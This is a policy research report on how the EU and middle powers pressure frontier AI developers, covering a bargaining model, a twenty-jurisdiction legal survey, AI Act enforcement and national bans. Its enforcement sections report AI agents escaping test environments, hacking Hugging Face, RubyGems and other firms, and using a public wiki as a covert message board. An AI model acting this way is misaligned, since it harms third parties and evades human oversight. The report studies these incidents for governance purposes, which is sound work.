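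Joint action fails if members can quietly drop out. Every country benefits when the developer makes its model safer, whether or not that country joined the threat, and a country that keeps buying while the others boycott gains an advantage over them. The EU reduces this problem because its rules legally bind all its members, but Canada, Japan and Australia have no such arrangement.

### Why the threat is weakest against the worst risks

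A government that blocks a chatbot to protect children can expect fewer children in that country to use it. Blocking a model at home achieves much less if the worry is that it helps criminals hack hospitals, because the criminals can work from a country where it is still on sale. The block may even leave the state worse off if its own defenders lose the tool.

When a state excludes a developer over such a risk, the main benefit is that companies will take its next threat seriously. In the model, V is therefore lower, and so is p, for the dangers that writers on frontier safety worry about most.

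The profit at risk may also be smaller than a developer's sales suggest. Leicht points out that the computers used to run models are easy to switch to other work. When computing is scarce, a developer that loses Dutch customers can sell the same capacity to someone else. In a glut, that capacity would be hard to resell, so each lost customer would hurt Anthropic, which has committed to paying huge sums for computing.

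### Two demands compared

In the imaginary country with 5 million users and the weak substitute, the developer would pay up to $310 million a year to comply.

First suppose the government demands two local changes, an age check at sign-up and a safety report in the national language, which together cost $10 million a year. The developer would readily comply, even if it put the chance of exclusion at only 2%, because 2% of $600 million is $12 million.

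Now suppose the government demands an extra month of testing before any new model goes on sale anywhere in the world. The developer sells $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. If each delay loses it a tenth of one quarter's sales to faster rivals, and half of those sales are profit, each delay costs $850 million. The developer would refuse even if it were certain to be excluded from the country's market, because that whole market earns it only $600 million.

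The developer could also launch the model on time everywhere else and a month late in that country. The government would then have put its own firms at a month's disadvantage without making the model any safer.

Some model-level changes are cheap, though. If the government asked for one more test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, at a cost of $20 million, the developer would probably run it, and the results would be useful everywhere. Under this theory, a state's influence depends on the cost of what it asks for, so a small state can obtain a cheap change that applies worldwide, while even a large state would struggle to obtain an expensive one.

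### Can a developer comply in Europe alone?

In an April 2026 article, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, Christoph argues that a developer can sell everyone the same model and give only Europeans fuller documentation. Christoph allows an exception at the frontier, where rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. The EU could then shape practice everywhere if it specifies those rules early enough.

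Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, holds the opposing view that the EU code's safety measures act on the model itself, so the code would become a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

The answer varies from duty to duty:

| Duty | Could a developer do it for one market only? |
|---|---|
| Write a safety report | Yes, cheaply |
| Report incidents to a regulator | Yes, though it may have to monitor all users to find them |
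| Filter requests and answers on its servers | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Test for dangerous abilities before launch | No, if it sells the same model everywhere, but it can choose which governments see the results |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by keeping two versions |
| Protect the weights from theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy |

A developer could limit a model's release in Europe alone or everywhere. Guidance on the EU's rules suggests measures such as staged access, vetted users and limits on publishing a model's parameters, according to GGI, an international alliance of law and accounting firms. GGI says Anthropic, which signed the code, appears to be doing this with its Mythos model. But Anthropic had its own reason to restrict a model with unusual hacking ability, so its restrictions don't show that the code caused the decision.

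Christoph's February article proposes a different way to get the most out of divisible duties. If regulators in Brussels, Tokyo and Canberra all accept one standard summary of a model's tests, a developer has little reason to prepare a separate package for each. The summary would state which version the testers examined, how much access they had, what methods they used and which dangers they looked for. This lowers C in the bargaining model, so the developer may comply even if it doubts that anyone would exclude it.

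This is somewhat urgent because Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's warning that companies are already building separate packages for each jurisdiction, which will become expensive to merge. However, the safety gain would be modest. A regulator in Canberra could learn more about the tests by reading the EU's report, but the developer would not have run any additional tests.

### Open-weight models

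Open models, whose weights anyone can download, lower D, the state's loss from excluding a closed developer, and so make the state's threats more believable. They help less the further they lag behind closed models. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral* (Leicht, 2025) put the best open models roughly half a year behind in July 2025. Leicht also doubts that the supply is reliable, because Western companies find it hard to earn money from models they give away, and China might stop publishing its best ones once other countries depend on them.

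Open models don't help a state change how their makers behave. Hirschman's 1970 book distinguished two responses to a bad supplier, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining or pressing for changes). A hospital that has downloaded a model can exit easily but has almost no voice. It has no contract to cancel or fee to withhold, and the company can't repair or withdraw a copy that runs on the hospital's own computers.

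Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable* that the EU can hardly enforce its rules for open models. Providers declare their own compliance, regulators can't check it, and developers outside Europe face no real penalty for ignoring the rules.

A threat to switch to an open model may also be less credible when a government's complaint is about safety, because anyone running an open model can remove its safeguards and many users will not have the means to monitor for misuse. If a government threatened to move its country's hospitals to an open model because a closed one was not safe enough, the developer could well conclude that it was bluffing.

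### Pressure from Washington

Retaliation, the R in the model, is easier to estimate now that American officials discuss it publicly. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, attributed "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with Europe on AI to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms.

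In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. World Commerce Review cites a Reuters report that the proposal followed objections from large technology companies. The same article argues that a lack of readiness was not the only reason for the delay. It adds that some member states and parts of the Commission also wanted it, so Washington was not solely responsible. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* likewise says the new Commission took office promising simpler rules and more competitiveness.

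The delay covered duties on high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applications. The Commission kept the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier safety. So the delay shows that the EU will retreat under pressure from several sides, but it is weaker evidence about the rules for frontier developers. Those rules may have survived because they put little burden on developers.

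The bargaining model above treats retaliation as a fixed amount, but a company is more likely to ask its government for help when a demand is expensive. If the demand for a month's delay raised expected retaliation from $1 billion to $4 billion, the chance of exclusion in the 5-million-user example would fall from 52% to 22%. Costly demands thus fail both because the developer has more reason to refuse and because the state has less reason to carry out its threat.

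### Leicht's critique

Leicht's essay on AI safety and middle powers, from early 2026, is the fullest argument that this kind of pressure no longer works. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's code a very effective way of putting the AI Act's most safety-related parts into practice. But he doubts the code can be enforced once it becomes a burden to developers, who can turn to Washington and use their own economic weight.

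Leicht also thinks the timing has changed, writing that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." Rules with effects abroad work best when few people are paying attention. Mid-level officials agree on the details, companies build compliance departments, and by the time politicians notice, the rules are hard to remove. He thinks this may be how the EU's data-protection law succeeded. Each later attempt meets opposition sooner. Heads of government now deal with AI themselves and are reluctant to leave it to Brussels, and the American administration watches closely for foreign rules on its companies. Leicht expects a change of president to bring little relief.

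Leicht is harsher about international agreements. Campaigners who called for "red lines" on AI at the United Nations hope to have a framework ready when politicians finally take an interest. Leicht replies that no US government will let other countries decide what it does on AI. He credits one paper, by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, with admitting that real pressure would require middle powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks no group of governments would hold to that plan, since any member would gain by defecting.

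Finally, Leicht argues that the effort does damage. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety proposals as "European-style". In middle powers, safety advocates ask governments to use their limited influence over Washington for the whole world's benefit, and ministers stop listening to the advocates on other issues. The effort also takes up limited people and money, which Leicht would put into defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and into helping economies cope with AI. He allows that middle powers might one day influence AI development again if they first become strong by pursuing their own interests.

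### Replies to Leicht

Leicht calls the AI Act a snapshot of what people assumed in 2023. Some defenders of the EU's approach argue in Tech Policy Press that the code of practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped to draft, lets officials update what they expect of developers without reopening the law. That is a good reply to the concern that the rules will go out of date, but it doesn't address enforcement.

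Others had made a more general case before Leicht's essay. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) accepts that many countries are moving away from binding rules, and says the code is useful partly for the lessons it offers them. Soder and Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025) is closer to Leicht than the other two, because it says success will depend on political will and on institutions able to enforce the code.

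Christoph's argument about easy compliance is the strongest reply, because it hardly depends on threats. He points out that frontier labs have themselves asked for clearer guidance. A company that can satisfy several governments with one test report has little reason to complain to the White House. Leicht objects mainly to rules that become burdensome, so the two could agree on rules that are easy to follow, though they would still disagree about how valuable those rules are.

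Leicht's other writing also suggests that Washington's power to retaliate has limits. *In the Race for AI Supremacy* observes that a great power's strategy may suffer if it drives important partners towards its rival. *Import Imperatives* says that cutting off customers would destroy the exporting country's credibility, and its companies' business, for quite a long time. Tariffs would do the United States less harm, and officials have already linked them to digital rules. But if tariffs lead allies to turn to Chinese models, the American companies they are meant to protect will lose customers.

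Schwab and colleagues see an opportunity in shared requirements, citing an argument that when several sizeable economies agree on what they demand of AI systems, developers' incentives change, wherever they are based. This is the coalition case in the bargaining model, and it needs governments to have demands in common. Schwab and colleagues concluded that the published record could not yet settle Leicht's case, because existing inventories list countries' AI laws but not what those laws require, of whom, or with what force.

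## Legal evidence: what twenty jurisdictions require of model developers

Whether middle powers can still influence frontier developers through law depends partly on what their laws require developers to do. In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues read the laws, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions and split them into separate provisions. For each provision, they recorded who has to act, at what point in a model's life, and what happens if they don't.

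They searched for four kinds of provision: duties to assess whether AI could cause industry-wide or society-wide harm, duties to test AI or check claims about it, prohibitions (with any means of detecting breaches), and duties to report serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. South Africa, for example, has none of the four, because the government withdrew the only candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026. In total, they recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

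### Many rules, few of them binding on developers

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules or proposals in at least three of the four areas. (The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, possibly because Schwab and colleagues list Taiwan as having testing rules in one part of the paper and none in another.) Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil 18, while about half the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

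Most binding duties fall on organisations that use, buy or distribute AI. Of the 136 provisions on testing and checking, for example, 43 apply to organisations that use AI in their work, 40 to the companies that provide it and 30 to national authorities. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only four of those six require anyone to carry out a test or check. Two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract leaves out the Korean article and concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires a developer to carry out evaluations.

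New South Wales instead puts the duty on the state agencies that use AI. Its assessment framework requires them to determine whether an AI system would resist being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception. People who worry about frontier AI want answers to these questions. But an agency in Sydney has to answer them about a model that a company in California built, and the company has no duty to help.

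Even rules that call for a test rarely state what would count as failing. In 90 of the 136 provisions, the organisation may check itself. Only two documents mention uplift tests, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it, for example in making a pathogen. One is the EU's code of practice and the other is a description of methods by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies choose to submit. Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating models, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds.

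Prohibitions follow the same pattern. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 ban a use of AI and 24 ban a capability. A ban on use punishes, for example, the person who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate, while a ban on a capability could require the developer to show before release that its model can't make one. No prohibition takes effect at a set capability threshold. One concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

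Nine provisions ask developers to report serious incidents. Three of them are binding and in force, and all three are EU law.

Leicht has advised middle powers to focus on how people use AI and leave its development alone. Schwab and colleagues observe that most of these states already do so in effect. That doesn't show the advice is good, since a government may regulate hospitals and banks simply because it already has regulators for them. Four-fifths of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they had anything to do with AI.

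### Heavy users do not have the toughest laws

If wide use of AI gave states power over developers, we might expect the states that use it most to have the most demanding laws. Comparing Microsoft's figures for AI use with the legal findings does not show this pattern.

| | People aged 15–64 using AI, mid-2026 (%) | Binding provisions that apply there | Binding duties on model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
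| United Arab Emirates | 73.3 | 2 | No |
| France | 49.6 | 26 | Yes, from the EU |
| South Korea | 40.6 | 8 | Yes |
| Germany | 32.3 | 26 | Yes, from the EU |
| Japan | 24.7 | 0 | No |

The two Emirati provisions apply only in Dubai's financial free zone. A much larger share of people use AI in France than in Germany, but the two countries have the same binding rules because all of those rules come from the EU.

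The table does not prove that countries that use AI heavily lack influence, because a state may have influence and choose not to use it. The Emirates, for example, may be reluctant to burden companies in which an Abu Dhabi fund has invested. Still, the pattern fits a theory based on market size and institutional strength better than one based on how many people use chatbots.

### Five countries in more detail

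**South Korea** comes closest to the EU. The National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, the Act became law in January 2025, and the government issued the decree that fills in the details a year later. The Act requires "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that put AI into products, to assess and manage risks. Under the decree, a model belongs to the most advanced class only if it used at least 10^26 training operations, is state of the art, and meets a test of how severe its risks are. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to extra duties in the EU but falls outside the Korean class.

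The Act does not name weapons or loss of control among its risks, and it does not set up a channel for reporting incidents. The only Korean reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, although the government was consulting on a further rule for the most powerful models. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a frontier developer could earn in less than a minute.

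**Japan** has 25 provisions, none of them binding, but an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The government's 2026 purchasing guideline sets many firm requirements for suppliers, who must pass checks before release and again after a major model update.

**Brazil** has more binding provisions than any jurisdiction except the EU, but they come from criminal law, the courts and the electoral authority. For example, courts must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. An electoral rule covers whoever distributes synthetic campaign material, not the developer of the model that made it. A general AI bill would bind developers, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years.

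**Kenya** and **Nigeria** have drafted some of the most demanding duties for developers outside the EU, but neither has passed them. Kenya's 2026 bill would require providers to assess systemic risks and would create an AI commissioner with power to enforce the rules. Nigeria's proposals, part of a wider digital economy bill, would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Countries with bigger AI industries have mostly preferred voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that regulatory ambition falls as a country's AI industry grows, but a sample of twenty jurisdictions, chosen partly for regional spread, can't establish whether it does.

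Even if Kenya's bill passed, its commissioner would still have to persuade developers that losing Kenyan customers mattered. Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, suggests that a country could instead keep its own record of serious incidents, using the EU code's categories, and pass it to the EU's AI Office, which can compel a developer to answer. Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner would tend to set the agenda.

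### What the mapping cannot show

Schwab and colleagues recorded what the texts require, so their data don't show whether companies comply. Their interviews show that practice can differ greatly from the text. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies tell customers when they are talking to AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves, though no binding law requires it. In the Emirates, the central bank's guidance is formally non-binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

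All three cases, including Japan's, concern firms that depend on a local authority for a licence or a sale, or at least for their reputation with local shoppers, so they are weak evidence of how a ministry's guidance would affect a company in San Francisco.

The researchers also left out voluntary commitments by companies, as well as defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. None of them read Korean well enough to work without machine translation, so they relied on checks and an outside expert for South Korea, the country that matters most after the EU. They stopped collecting evidence on 30 July 2026, three days before the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on the largest models.

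### The EU's duties for the largest models

All companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. These developers have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect their models against theft and attack. A developer whose model is above the threshold of 10^25 operations can argue that the model is an exception. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the large-scale risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

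The law gives little detail on how to do this. The code of practice gives more, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign the code. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta had refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

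Under the Act, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that the developer has complied. Only an official European standard would do that, and none yet exists for these models. A company that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and show how it does so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them either to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters another way.

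The code also leaves developers a good deal of discretion. If a model nearly causes a disaster, the developer knows the most about the event, but it has to tell the AI Office only if it judges that the near miss has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe.

In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amending act in force by the end of July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It left Article 55 unchanged and moved some incident reports from national authorities to the AI Office. But it removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice valid for every company, including those that refused to sign.

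### The powers since August

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the enforcement powers it now has.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
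| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a developer for giving an incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking a rule. Before it orders a change under Article 93, it normally talks to the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) adds that officials may question the developer's staff.

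The maximum fines can be large enough to change a developer's behavior if the developer expects to have to pay them. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. In the bargaining example from the previous section, an extra month of testing cost the developer $850 million. A developer certain of the maximum fine would therefore do the tests, but one that put the chance at one in ten would not, because the expected fine would be only $100 million.

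The Commission's capacity affects how developers judge that chance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office can also hire outside help. METR, which tests frontier models, has a contract to support the office's methods for assessing loss of control.

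### What the Commission has done

The powers arrived amid a scandal over AI models hacking other companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three companies during security tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July.

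On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. The requests covered security, testing by outsiders, and monitoring of models after release, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) quotes the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

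More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission acknowledged receiving an incident report about it. On 11 September researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the attack (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

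That same day Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to a summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the matter as being at the questioning stage.

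The Commission moved fairly quickly from cooperation to formal demands, taking under four months. It had announced no fine, order or binding commitment by late November.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Most of the Act works like a product-safety law, with the manufacturer's duties and the authorities' powers starting when a product goes on the European market. The July hacks happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in press reports argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Office's authority.

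The Commission takes the opposite view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the Commission has the powers, but thinks the AI Office needs more staff and political backing to use them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus.

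Suppose a developer sells model A in Europe and is testing model B, which is twice as capable, in California. Model B breaks into a hospital's network. If the Commission is right, the developer already owed it a risk assessment of model B. If the lawyers are right, the duty begins only when the developer brings model B to market, and the developer could avoid it by never selling the model. A court might also decide that model B is only a later version of model A, so the duties for model A could cover it.

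Even if the legal argument succeeded, enforcement would be difficult. The Commission's strongest penalty is to remove a model from the European market, and model B isn't on it. A recall order would have to target model A, which wasn't at fault. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that companies could also say they had fixed the fault or switched to a different model. A fine avoids that difficulty, because a company pays it out of worldwide turnover, but only if the Act covers the conduct.

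### What developers changed, and whether California would have sufficed

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025, two months after the EU published its code. It requires large frontier developers to publish reports on their models and a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer has to test the model | The developer publishes its own plan and has to follow it |
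| Incidents | Serious incidents, loosely defined | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death or injury |
| Use inside the company | Disputed | The developer sends the state summaries of its risk assessments |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover, or removal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation |

The EU's rules are stronger on testing and penalties, while California's are clearer about models that a company uses only internally, which is where the summer's trouble arose. But California requires less of the developer after an incident. It treats a loss of control as reportable mainly when someone is hurt, so a developer may well not have to report a hack that injured nobody.

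The changes that one can trace to the EU so far look like this:

| What developers did | Does it bear on frontier safety? | Does it reach users elsewhere? | Would SB 53 have brought it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan to watermark Claude's text | Hardly | Possibly | No |
| OpenAI's summaries of training data | Hardly | Yes, anyone can read them | No |
| Incident reports and answers to the AI Office | Yes | Only if they lead to changes | Partly |
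| Access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes | Only if the results lead to changes | No |
| Security improvements after the hacks | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as would the embarrassment |

The first two effects, reported in Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), are the clearest that European law has had. They help readers spot AI-written text and help authors find out whether a company used their work, but they don't stop a model from breaking into Hugging Face. Microsoft told Axios that it had changed its internal governance and risk management, which might matter more but is hard to judge from outside.

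By 10 September the cybersecurity agency was testing both models, which are among the most capable available at hacking. Anthropic had offered access to an earlier Mythos model before August, when the Commission could not yet require it. The company might have given access without the new powers, or it might have volunteered because it expected them. California's law gives foreign agencies no such access, so the EU probably deserves some credit for the tests. The tests would change the models themselves only if the agency found a fault and the developer fixed it for everyone. Neither has announced such a fix.

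Of the changes, the security improvements matter most for safety and are the hardest to credit to Brussels. The Commission told Euractiv that it was assessing improvements the companies had recently made. A company whose agents have just attacked a business partner has strong reasons to fix its test environments, whoever regulates it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. In this case the developers were asking for more than the Commission, whose spokesperson responded to the proposal by saying that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

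The EU's rules cover some models that California's miss, namely those trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and Chinese models whose makers sell in Europe but do little business in California. Most of these are not among the most capable models. For the leading American companies, the EU's rules add the power to order a change. Pandit suggested to Soares that the Commission could require a developer to keep its agents off the internet until it has solved the safety problem. Such an order would count as model-level because it would change how the company tests every model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to order this in advance.

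## Case reports: bans, blocks and summonses by single states

Since 2023, individual governments have acted sooner and more bluntly than the European Commission. Authorities in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked, or tried to block, their residents' access to a chatbot. Canadian ministers have called OpenAI to Ottawa to explain why it did not alert the police about a user who later killed eight people.

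Developers rarely publish revenue by country, so this section uses a country's share of world output to approximate the size of its market. Italy and Canada each produce about 2%, Indonesia a little over 1% and Malaysia about 0.4%. None of these countries could hurt a leading developer much by closing its own market alone.

### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which lets a national authority impose such a limit while it investigates. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The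 Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported.

The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine demands, seven of them due by 30 April. These were the main ones:

| Demand | Who would notice |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice on how OpenAI uses personal data in training | Anyone who visits the website |
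| Offer tools for objecting to that use and for correcting or deleting false information | "At least" people connecting from Italy |
| Ask users their age before letting them back in | People connecting from Italy |
| Stop citing the contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data | Not limited to Italy |
| Advertise these rights on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites | People in Italy |

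ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the first order, and OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it had met the conditions. These were easy to meet, and none concerned what the model could do. The age check relied on the age users typed in, with a plan for proper verification due later. The demand about training changed the legal basis OpenAI gave for using people's data, but didn't affect the data itself unless someone objected.

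Italy's EU membership also strengthened its position. All member states apply the same data-protection law, and by the time the ban ended their regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had refused Italy's demands, it would probably have faced the same order in France and Germany.

The Garante kept investigating and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly on the grounds that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open about it (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). The judgment also cancelled a public awareness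 campaign that the Garante had ordered OpenAI to run (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*).

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes Italy's decision to fine OpenAI as the only final one of its kind in Europe. The fine did not survive, and at €15 million it was less than half a day of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI made the changes Italy obtained within a month in 2023 because it wanted to reopen a service, and the fine led to no further changes.

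### Italy and DeepSeek, 2025

On 28 January 2025, in *IA* (2025), the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it kept them in China, and warned of a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek answered the next day that it was not subject to the GDPR, had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It had also taken its app out of the Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned it from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that DeepSeek stored the data in China, published its privacy policy only in English and had appointed no representative in the EU.

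The app disappeared from the stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it and the website still worked, Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. DeepSeek gave its chatbot away and had no office outside China, so it had almost no profit at risk in Italy and no staff or property there for the Garante to reach.

Italy had more success with a consumer case. On 2 April 2025 its competition and consumer authority (AGCM) opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek did enough to warn users about hallucinations, the false answers that chatbots make up. It closed the case on 16 December by making a set of promises from DeepSeek binding. The decision (AGCM, 2025) includes the official record of a test conversation on 10 December, in which the chatbot replied in Italian. The authority could apparently still use DeepSeek without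 difficulty more than ten months after the Garante's ban.

Most of the promises were local. DeepSeek agreed to show permanent warnings in Italian to anyone who writes to the chatbot in Italian, and Italian terms of service to anyone connecting from Italy. AGCM called this the first national version of the site.

DeepSeek also promised to make its models hallucinate less, a change that would affect every user. It said it would filter low-quality material out of the training data, train the models further on specialised questions and answers, and have them consult authoritative sources. Of all the promises in these cases, this comes closest to a change in how a developer trains its models.

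DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations is still weak evidence of Italian influence, because DeepSeek had told AGCM that it was already improving its training data to do so, and any developer wants a more accurate model. AGCM set no target rate and considered the warnings enough to settle the case without the technical work. The AI safety consultant Fang Liang said in The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) that "the technical improvements are harder to guarantee" than changes to the interface. AGCM can fine DeepSeek up to €10 million if it breaks its commitments, but might struggle to collect from a company based entirely in China.

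AGCM later reached similar settlements with Mistral and with Nova AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), only DeepSeek's settlement included a promise to invest in better technology.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images that users made and spread this way at 23,000 or more. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. Several governments moved within days of each other:

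| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to respond |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia restricts access to Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| By 15 January | X announces limits on Grok's image tools |
| 21 January | X meets Malaysian officials |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access |
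| 1 February | Indonesia restores access, with conditions |

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, citing a "serious violation of human rights and dignity", according to Nangoy (2026), in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*. Malaysia's communications regulator temporarily restricted access after sending notices to the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*. Malaysia also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* reported.

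X's response combined worldwide and local changes. It said Grok's account would no longer let any user edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images through the account. X promised to block the creation of new images of people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images are illegal, according to LexisNexis. Users in a country that had made no demand therefore got the editing limit but not the full ban. The changes were filters on the product, and X announced no retraining of the underlying model.

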